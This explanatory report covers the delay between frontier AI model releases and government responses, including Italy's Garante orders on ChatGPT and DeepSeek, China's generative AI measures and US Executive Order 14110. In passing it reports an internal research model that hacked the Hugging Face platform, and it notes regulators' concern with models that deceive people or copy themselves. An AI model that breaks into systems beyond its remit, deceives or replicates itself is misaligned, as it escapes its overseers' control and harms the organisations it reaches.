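# The lag between frontier AI releases and government policy responses

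## Releases, responses and how to measure the time between them

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI brought this technology to a mass public with the chatbot ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. OpenAI and its rivals have since released new models every few months, and governments have responded with hearings, orders, testing institutes and laws. Some responses came within hours of the event that prompted them, and others took years.

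The response lag is the number of days from a dated trigger, usually a model's release and sometimes an incident, to a named government action. Concern about the lag is common. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), for example, begins from a growing worry that governance is failing to keep pace with AI. Measurements of the lag are much rarer, partly because neither "release" nor "response" has a single obvious date.

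### Three ways a model comes into use

"Frontier" is a relative term, so a model that counted as frontier in 2023 would not count as frontier now. Companies also apply the word to their own products. For example, OpenAI describes Astra as a "new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Most frontier models are released publicly, so anyone, or anyone who pays, can use them. In a limited release, the company chooses the users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find security flaws in software, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Daybreak, which includes two access tiers for approved cyber defenders (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). Google first launched its newest frontier model only to vetted cyber defenders, then made it broadly available on 13 October 2026 (Evertune, 2026).

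A company can also use a model for internal research without offering it to customers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* mentions one such research model, which hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An internal model has no release date, so the public and most officials may first hear of it through an incident.

One model can take more than one of these routes. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. The safeguards in Fable 5, the first public version, passed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was instead released in stages.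 According to LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*, it was introduced to a limited set of organizations on 3 September 2026, and ordinary subscribers were due to get it in the following days.

### Government responses in order of force

Lawyers distinguish hard law, which binds people and carries penalties, from soft law, which is voluntary and relies on moral or reputational pressure. Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, uses that division for technology rules in general. Responses to frontier AI need a finer scale, running roughly from weakest to strongest:

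1. Statement or hearing: an official voices concern, or a legislative committee questions company executives. Nobody has to change anything afterwards.
2. Voluntary commitment: companies promise a government that they will do something, such as testing models before release. A broken promise costs them reputation.
3. Order under existing powers: an agency uses legal authority that it held before the trigger, for example under privacy law, to require or forbid something.
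4. New executive order: a head of government directs the executive branch. In the United States such an order binds federal agencies, reaches companies only through powers that the constitution or Congress has already granted, and lasts until a president revokes it.
5. Statute adopted: the legislature has passed a law and any required signature is on it.
6. Statute in force: the law has legal effect, although some of its duties may start later.
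7. Statute enforceable: a regulator or court can impose penalties on those who break it.

A response is binding if someone is legally required to obey it, which excludes hearings and voluntary commitments. The scale reflects legal reach and durability better than immediate effect. An agency's order can take a product off the market the same day, while a newly adopted statute may change nothing for a year. A law is also adopted, enters into force and becomes enforceable at different points, so there are at least three correct ways to measure how long it took.

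Counting policy documents does not measure how much each one requires anyone to do. Hung and colleagues examined 684 proposed and enacted US federal AI governance documents and found that most of those that mentioned a given risk or sector covered it in a few sentences at most. They treat their figures as a measure of attention and warn that wide coverage does not guarantee effective governance.

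### Where the days go

A response lag has three parts. The recognition lag runs from the trigger until a government notices a problem. The decision lag runs from then until the government chooses an action, and the implementation lag runs from then until the action takes effect. Economists have long divided fiscal policy delays in much the same way.

Suppose a company releases a chatbot on 1 March. A privacy agency opens an inquiry on 1 April and orders changes on 1 June, with the order taking effect on 1 July. Recognition takes 31 days, decision 61 and implementation 30, so the response lag is 122 days.

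For new rules, the decision lag tends to be the longest. Karanai Margan describes the standard American procedure, notice and comment. Regulators spend months or years drafting a proposed rule before they publish it, then collect public comments, revise the text and publish the final version. In a variant called direct final rulemaking, the agency skips the proposal stage, and the rule takes effect unless someone objects within a set number of days. Agencies reserve this for minor and uncontroversial rules, which excludes almost anything about frontier AI. In another variant, negotiated rulemaking, the agency first works out a draft with industry and interest groups, then puts it through the standard procedure. This adds a step but may reduce conflict later.

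Some of the delay is deliberate. Karanai Margan argues that regulators hold back because early rules can stifle a useful technology, and because many technologies fail before they need any rules. Other delays serve no purpose, as when a technology spans several industries and agencies lose time deciding which of them is in charge. The length of a delay doesn't show whether a regulator was gathering evidence or waiting for another agency to act.

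### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, a pattern scholars call the pacing problem. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, cite the legal scholar Gary Marchant and co-authors (2011) for the term, and describe a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up. Legislators and regulators write rules to last, and the procedures that make a rule durable also make it slow to write and amend, so even a fully staffed and well-meaning agency would face the problem.

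Karanai Margan uses the term "pacing problem" more narrowly. Rules normally trail inventions, in this view, and the problem begins only when the lag becomes "inordinate and unreasonable". That is sensible, but it means that a count of days cannot establish a pacing problem unless someone also judges how long would have been reasonable. Industrial technologies took years or decades to spread through the market, which left regulators time to write rules. Digital technologies leave less time because they spread far faster, and they keep changing during drafting, so a rule can be out of date on the day it takes effect.

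David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Intervening is easy early in a technology's life, when nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and it is hard to change. For example, a chatbot's maker could withdraw it in its first week with little disruption, but nobody yet knows what millions of people will do with it. Two years later, the evidence exists, but withdrawing the chatbot would disrupt the companies that have built products on it.

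The two ideas are easy to confuse. A government that could legislate overnight would solve the pacing problem but still face the dilemma, because it would have almost no evidence to guide it. A short lag is therefore not always good. Carvão and colleagues cite work reporting that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after the systems were in wide use, which fits the early half of the dilemma. Limited release eases the trade-off a little, because a small group of users produces some evidence while the system is still easy to withdraw. Internal use may worsen it if the company learns about its model and officials learn nothing.

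### The pace of releases

OpenAI has the longest run of releases to measure. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) gives the dates of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives the date of GPT-5.2. The date of GPT-5.1 comes from Wikipedia's *GPT-5.1*, that of GPT-5.5 from Quartz, and those of the newest pair from Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and *Timeline of AI and language models*, a chronology on LifeArchitect.ai, lists it under that month. The Chinese company DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates each of its models to the day. *Anthropic's large language models*, on systems-analysis.ru, places Claude 3 in March 2024, and *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, places the restricted rollout of Mythos Preview in early April 2026.

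| Date | Company | Model | Route | Days since OpenAI's previous flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Public | |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Public | 104 |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 | Public | |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | Public | |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Public | 113 (after o3) |
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | Public | 97 |
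| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 | Public | |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Public | 29 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Public | 84 |
| Early April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Limited | |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Public | 49 |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 | Public preview | |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Public | |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 77 |
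| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Limited, then public | 56 |
| 13 October 2026 | Google | Newest frontier model | Public, after limited launch | |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Public | |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Public | 75 |

A flagship here is the model that a company presents as its most capable for general work, which excludes small, cheap and coding-only versions. The seven intervals between OpenAI flagships from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra have a median of 75 days. Also counting GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI launched on 5 February 2026, would lower the median to 56 days.

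OpenAI used to release flagship models less often. Between ChatGPT and GPT-5, it released five models that could count as flagships: GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3. Using AI News Today's dates for the last three, the median interval between releases was about 118 days, though 426 days passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Anthropic's recent pace is close to OpenAI's. Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 came 153 days apart, with Fable 5.1 between them, so the average interval was about 77 days. DeepSeek takes longer, with a median interval of 123 days between its main models from V3 in December 2024 to V4 in April 2026.

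Counts for the whole industry give far shorter gaps. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) draws on a tracker of 223 releases by ten companies. OpenAI accounts for 63 of those, many times its number of flagships, so the tracker must include a lot of minor versions. Keenable's narrower measure, the gap between models that took the lead on benchmarks, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Releases have sped up on all these measures, though not steadily.

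Companies also retire models quickly. OpenAI had removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT by 11 March 2026, 119 days after releasing it. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the company plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chat on 23 December, after 167 days. The hypothetical privacy agency above, with its 122-day lag, would have finished its work on GPT-5.1 three days after the model left ChatGPT.

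### Converting days into releases

Dividing a response lag by the release interval gives the number of releases that pass in the meantime:

releases passed = response lag ÷ release interval

The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply 976 days after ChatGPT's release. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 came out 97 days apart, and at that pace one company would make about ten flagship releases in 976 days. At the median gap of 75 days, it would make 13.

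These figures estimate how many releases would fit into a 976-day lag that began today, at the current pace. OpenAI released five flagships during the actual 976 days because it was releasing them more slowly then. Using the industry-wide interval of four days instead gives 244 releases, but that number is high more because the tracker includes so many models than because any government was slow. The calculation is most useful when the lag and the release interval concern the same company, or at least the same class of model.

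### What the method cannot settle

The measured lag depends on which release is chosen as the trigger. Counted from GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT, the European lag falls from 976 days to 872. Staged releases make the choice harder. An order issued on 1 July 2026 would have come 22 days after the public release of Fable 5 but almost three months after the limited release of Mythos Preview. DeepSeek put V4 on its developer platform in April and released a finished V4-Pro 111 days later, on 13 August, and either date is defensible. When a government document names the event it responds to, that event is the best trigger. Otherwise, it is better to give the lag from both dates.

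Some responses were under way before the release. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, although Karanai Margan calls it an oxymoron for a regulator to write rules for something not yet invented. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models to the bill. Counting from ChatGPT omits the earlier drafting and so makes the process look shorter than it was. A bill that has not passed has only a minimum lag, which grows each day, so averaging completed laws alone also makes governments look faster than they are.

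A government action that follows a release was not necessarily caused by it, and frequent releases make coincidence likely. On a random day between the launches of GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship would have been about 37 days old on average. A government action unrelated to any model would therefore come, on average, about five weeks after OpenAI's latest flagship, and the gap would be shorter if other companies' releases were counted too.

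S&P Global (2026) described how Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 arrived in quick succession at the end of 2025, while a new executive order targeted state AI rules and an AI safety bill reached the governor of New York. The timing alone does not show that the models prompted the order or the bill. Stronger evidence would be an order that mentions the model, an official's account of why the government acted, or a draft law whose text changed after the release.

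## Italy and China: early binding rules on chatbots

Italy and China both acted on chatbots without waiting for a new statute. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order named ChatGPT, so it is clear which product prompted it. On 11 April, 12 days later, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI services, and the final version took effect on 15 August.

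### The powers of a data protection authority

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It covers companies based outside the EU if they offer a paid or free service to people inside it. Each member state has an authority that enforces the law. Under Article 58, these authorities can order a company to change how it processes data, and can limit or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it, so a ban on processing users' data in effect closes the service.

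When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main establishment normally takes the lead, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. In emergencies, Article 66 lets any authority concerned adopt provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. The Garante did not need this exception in March 2023 because OpenAI had no recognized establishment in the EU, so each national authority was free to act within its own borders.

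Italian procedure also sped up the decision. In urgent cases the Garante's president can issue an order alone, but it lapses unless the four-member board ratifies it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued the ChatGPT order on 30 March, and the board ratified it on 8 April.

### ChatGPT's month offline in Italy

The Garante acted in response to a data breach rather than to ChatGPT's release. The breach occurred on 20 March 2023 and involved users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). According to a later judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, the Garante intervened after press reports of the breach. The response lag was 120 days from ChatGPT's release but only 10 days from the breach.

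The Garante's main allegations were that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models and had not given users the information the GDPR requires, as Simmons & Simmons' *The Italian supervisory authority temporarily suspended ChatGPT* (2023) sets out. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists two further grounds. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. It also had no filter to check users' ages, although OpenAI aimed the service at people over 13.

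The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and told the authority that it would cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Talks moved quickly. OpenAI wrote on 3 April, its managers met the board by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the Garante named its price for lifting the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) contains nine conditions, seven of them due by 30 April:

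- publish a notice explaining how OpenAI uses personal data for training, addressed also to people who had never used ChatGPT;
- show users a link to that notice before they register;
- let non-users object to the use of their data;
- let users object as well;
- let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction is technically impossible;
- stop citing the contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
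- ask users in Italy for their age when they first log back in.

The other two conditions required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023), 29 days after the order and two days before the deadline. OpenAI had added an information page for users and non-users (Lewis Silkin, 2023). It also offered its opt-out form to all European users, not just Italians (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with forcing these changes. The dates support that, since OpenAI made the changes within 17 days of receiving a list of them, while it was shut out of the Italian market.

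### The fine and its annulment

The rest of the case took almost three years. The Garante brought formal charges on 26 January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, 703 days after ChatGPT's release. It announced the fine on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly and had no age checks. OpenAI had also failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach and had not carried out the required media campaign. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and promised to appeal, according to the Associated Press' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

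In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The judge upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and left the other nine undecided. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke the law when it launched ChatGPT.

The dispute over competence depended on when OpenAI became established in the EU. Ireland's data protection authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Italian charges and 261 days before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and it had sent Ireland the files on those that were continuing. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board,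 which brings the national authorities together. As the judge read the opinion, a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision is made. The judge added that an authority's competence should not depend on a debatable classification of each violation as finished or continuing.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, finds a gap in this reasoning. Ireland's competence comes from OpenAI's presence there, but the launch took place before that presence existed, so Ireland may be unable to punish it either, which would leave no authority able to do so. The objection is persuasive about the consequences, but the judge had a reason to want one clear cut-off date, since two authorities might otherwise claim the same violation.

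Under the court's test, the final Italian decision would have survived this challenge if the Garante had issued it before 15 February 2024, 442 days after ChatGPT's release. The case did not concern the emergency order of March 2023, which had already achieved most of its purpose. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment, but the Cross-Border Data Forum noted in March 2026 that the Garante might still appeal. As of that month, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

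### DeepSeek: ten days from release to block

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind its chatbot what data they collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to answer (Garante Privacy, *IA*, 2025). They replied on 29 January that they did not operate in Italy, had no plans to, had removed their app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. The Garante blocked the service the next day.

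The DeepSeek block was 12 times as fast as the ChatGPT order if both lags start at release. If the ChatGPT lag starts at the data breach, both took 10 days. The authority improved by recognizing the problem sooner. Millions of people had downloaded DeepSeek within days, according to Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), and by 2025 the authority knew what to ask a chatbot company. It had also worked out in 2023 how to apply Article 58 to such a company, which probably saved time, though the DeepSeek order does not mention that precedent.

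After the companies' answer, the Garante had no reason to wait for the rest of the 20 days. OpenAI had offered to cooperate, which gave the Garante something to negotiate about. DeepSeek denied that the law applied, and the Garante could reject that with little investigation because people in Italy could still use the website. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the other violations: an incomplete privacy policy available only in English, storage of data in China without the required safeguards, and no representative in the EU. The board evidently worked in a hurry, because its order dates DeepSeek's privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order itself.

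Unlike the 2023 order, this one imposed a "definitive" limitation, although the investigation had only just begun. The ban was still in place in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The order applies only to how the two companies handle Italians' data. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone in Italy could still download and run the model on their own computers.

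Other governments reacted within weeks, mostly by restricting their own employees:

| Government | Date in 2025 | Measure | Days since R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | Ban on processing Italians' data | 10 |
| Texas | 31 January | Ban on state government devices | 11 |
| Australia | 4 February | Ban on government systems and devices | 15 |
| South Korea | 6 February | Block on official devices | 17 |
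| South Korea | 15 February | Pause in new app downloads | 26 |
| Czech Republic | July | Ban in public administration | 162 to 192 |

GovTech gives the date of the Texas ban, and *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek* (Lim, 2025) reports the South Korean device ban. Taiwan barred public agencies from using DeepSeek at about the same time as Texas, according to *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (OECD, 2025). India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid all AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's survey of government actions (2026).

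A government can restrict its own devices quickly because it is acting as an employer and needs no power over the company. Australia also had an existing power to use, since the head of its Department of Home Affairs can issue security directions that bind all federal agencies. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* shows that this power had already been used against TikTok in April 2023.

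Measures that protected the general public were rarer. In South Korea, DeepSeek itself paused downloads while it worked with the privacy regulator (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025), and the app returned at the end of April. France and the Netherlands announced inquiries in January. A German data protection commissioner said in June that Germany had asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. The French, Dutch and German authorities enforce the same GDPR as the Garante, so the law alone does not explain why Italy moved first.

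### China's measures for generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on 11 April 2023. What prompted them is harder to identify than in Italy's case, because OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China. The draft came 132 days after ChatGPT's release but only 26 days after the search company Baidu presented Ernie Bot, the first prominent Chinese rival. The regulator took comments until 10 May and, with six other agencies, published the final text on 13 July as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023, 258 days after ChatGPT's release and 126 days after the draft.

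The measures are administrative rules, so they needed no vote in the legislature. They rest on several earlier statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. The regulator had also written two sets of rules for algorithms. One, in force since March 2022, governs recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a feed. The other covers "deep synthesis", or software that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. The regulator issued it on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. China therefore had a binding rule that covered chatbots 41 days after ChatGPT's release, though it had drafted the rule mainly to address deepfakes.

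Between April and July the regulator softened several duties that companies could hardly have met:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and public use | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Provider must take effective steps to improve its quality |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective steps to improve accuracy |
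| Prohibited output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Remove it promptly and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | As earlier laws provide |

A language model predicts plausible text, so no provider could guarantee that everything its model produced was true. The revised rules kept the central political requirements, under which providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of the state or harms national unity.

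### Security assessment and filing

The measures require a security assessment from any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". The phrase comes from a 2018 rule for online platforms, and in practice it covers almost any chatbot open to the public. A company first assesses its own model and sends the results to the cyberspace office of its province. Officials there review the documents and test the model, then pass the case to the national regulator. The last step is legally a filing, but companies treat it as a license and wait for it before they launch. A business that builds on a model somebody else has filed goes through a simpler registration with its province.

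A February 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee shows what the assessment measures. It lists 31 risks, ranging from political content and discrimination to breaches of trade secrets. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, then draw 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions the company has marked as off limits. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions, a limit meant to stop companies from passing with a model that refuses everything.

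Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect and 168 days after presenting it. Filing reverses the usual sequence because companies wait for the government before they release a service. By the regulator's count, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and more than 700 by the end of 2025. That is more than one new filing a day during 2025, so the procedure has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing many models.

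Later rules have added duties without replacing the measures. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and calls for better risk monitoring and ethical standards. In December 2025, the regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, partly to limit users' emotional dependence on them.

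### What the fast rules left out

Neither country's early rules dealt with dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help somebody break into computer systems or make a weapon. OpenAI could have met all nine Italian conditions with a model that could help with both. The Garante's DeepSeek order likewise concerned data handling, and it did not restrict the downloadable model. Chinese officials do examine a model's answers before release, but chiefly for prohibited content. The 2024 technical document tells companies to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in writing malware or making biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, discusses such dangers at greater length, but it is voluntary.

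Both governments acted quickly because they used existing powers, which covered privacy and content. The Garante could act in 10 days because the GDPR already defined what counted as a violation and what the regulator could order. No comparable law in Italy defined a dangerous capability in 2023, so an order on that ground would have needed new legislation first. China's regulator also had existing rules to use, an assessment procedure from 2018 and a deep synthesis rule from the week before ChatGPT's release.

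This explains the speed but does not fully answer the objection. An authority acting under a privacy law can address only privacy issues, however serious the other risks, and the Court of Rome showed how strictly a judge may enforce the limits of such a power. Existing powers do not guarantee speed either. In the spring of 2023, the Spanish, French, Polish and several German authorities held the same powers over OpenAI as the Garante. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, they opened investigations but had issued no final decision on the launch three years later.

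## The White House after ChatGPT: Executive Order 14110 and its repeal

The White House addressed the dangerous capabilities that the early Italian and Chinese rules had left out. It first asked companies for promises, and then President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 334 days after ChatGPT's release. The order lasted 448 days, until President Donald Trump revoked it.

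### From promises to an order

In May 2023, five to six months after ChatGPT's release, Biden told AI executives at a White House meeting that they were responsible for the safety of their products, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments on 21 July, 233 days after the release. They promised to test their models' security before release and to share information about risks, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) also lists among the commitments watermarks for AI-generated audio and images, and public reports on what each system can and cannot do.

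Much of the testing was to be red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find ways people could misuse it. Many AI companies already did this, as WilmerHale points out, so part of the promise required little new work. That probably helps explain why seven competitors could agree within three months of the meeting. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments "a valuable first step" but said that binding regulations had to follow.

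The executive order followed 101 days later. The White House had consulted AI developers and others for six months beforehand, according to DeepLearning.AI's *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, so the decision lag took up roughly half of the 334 days. An approaching summit may have influenced the timing. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Biden signed the order days before an international AI meeting in Britain that Vice President Kamala Harris was due to attend.

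The order's opening section cites the speed of AI progress but does not name any model, so the link to ChatGPT is weaker than in Italy's case. The order came 230 days after the release of GPT-4.

### What developers had to report

Biden relied mainly on the Defense Production Act for authority over companies. This 1950 law lets the president demand information from businesses to assess whether American industry can support national defense.

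*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its maker had added safeguards against such uses. Developers had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, who held the finished model's weights, and how they protected models in training and finished weights from theft.

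They also had to report the results of their red-teaming. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, wrote testing guidelines, this meant the results of any tests a company had run on a few named dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. The reporting provisions also did not let the government delay or block a release.

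The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. This part relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The figure is a total for all of training, although ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* described it as a rate per second.

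Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example that makes the number easier to picture. An Nvidia A100, a chip used to train AI models, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The threshold therefore corresponds to:

10^26 ÷ (1.9 × 10^20) ≈ 530,000 chip-weeks

A developer with 25,000 of these chips would need about 21 weeks to reach it at full speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their theoretical maximum. In money, it meant a training run of roughly $100 million, by the estimate of Anthropic's Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*

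The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would pass the general model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, had a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

Officials chose the 10^26 threshold to exempt existing models. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reports that an administration official told a briefing the threshold would miss current models but probably catch the next generation. TIME reported that GPT-4 had used about a fifth as much computation as the threshold, and that the amount used to train leading models was doubling every six months. On that trend, the first model would have crossed the threshold in about spring 2024.

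The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, but regulators can use it early. Heim and Koessler argue that developers can estimate it before training starts and that outsiders, such as cloud companies, can check it. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative but can't be run until the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend a computation threshold as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, which is largely how the order used it.

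Venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the computing threshold by asking what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. This is a weak objection to a reporting requirement, since a company could still train any model it liked as long as it told the government. Computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more persuasively that no clear scientific evidence supported using computation to measure risk. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said the measure was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models (ABC News).

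*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order also did not specify whether fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, counted toward the total. Fine-tuning usually adds little computation, but Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as increasing its training computation 5 to 20 times. A model at a fifth of the threshold might therefore perform like one at the threshold without its developer having to report it.

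### How agencies met their deadlines

The order gave agencies dozens of tasks, most with a deadline counted from the day of signing. These are some of them:

| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 28 January 2024 | Commerce: require reports from developers and propose rules for cloud companies |
| 150 days | 28 March 2024 | Treasury: publish advice for financial institutions on AI and cybersecurity |
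| 180 days | 27 April 2024 | Defense and Homeland Security: complete trials of AI that finds flaws in government software |
| 270 days | 26 July 2024 | Commerce, through NIST: write guidelines for red-teaming |
| 365 days | 29 October 2024 | Justice: report to the president on AI in criminal justice |

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 actions due in its first year. This was the administration's own assessment, but Commerce did meet the deadline that mattered most to frontier developers. On 26 January 2024, two days early, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were building or planning dual-use models. This was the first time the order imposed a requirement on any developer, 422 days after ChatGPT's release.

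Agencies could often meet a deadline without finishing a policy. The cloud provision, for example, required Commerce only to propose regulations within 90 days, and a proposal did not change what cloud companies had to do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes the resulting proposal, which would have required cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

Such deadlines depend on the president's willingness to enforce them. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that agencies later missed several deadlines Trump set, including one for the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state AI laws.

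### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

The January 2024 survey was a one-time demand for information, but the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis". Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, 317 days after the order.

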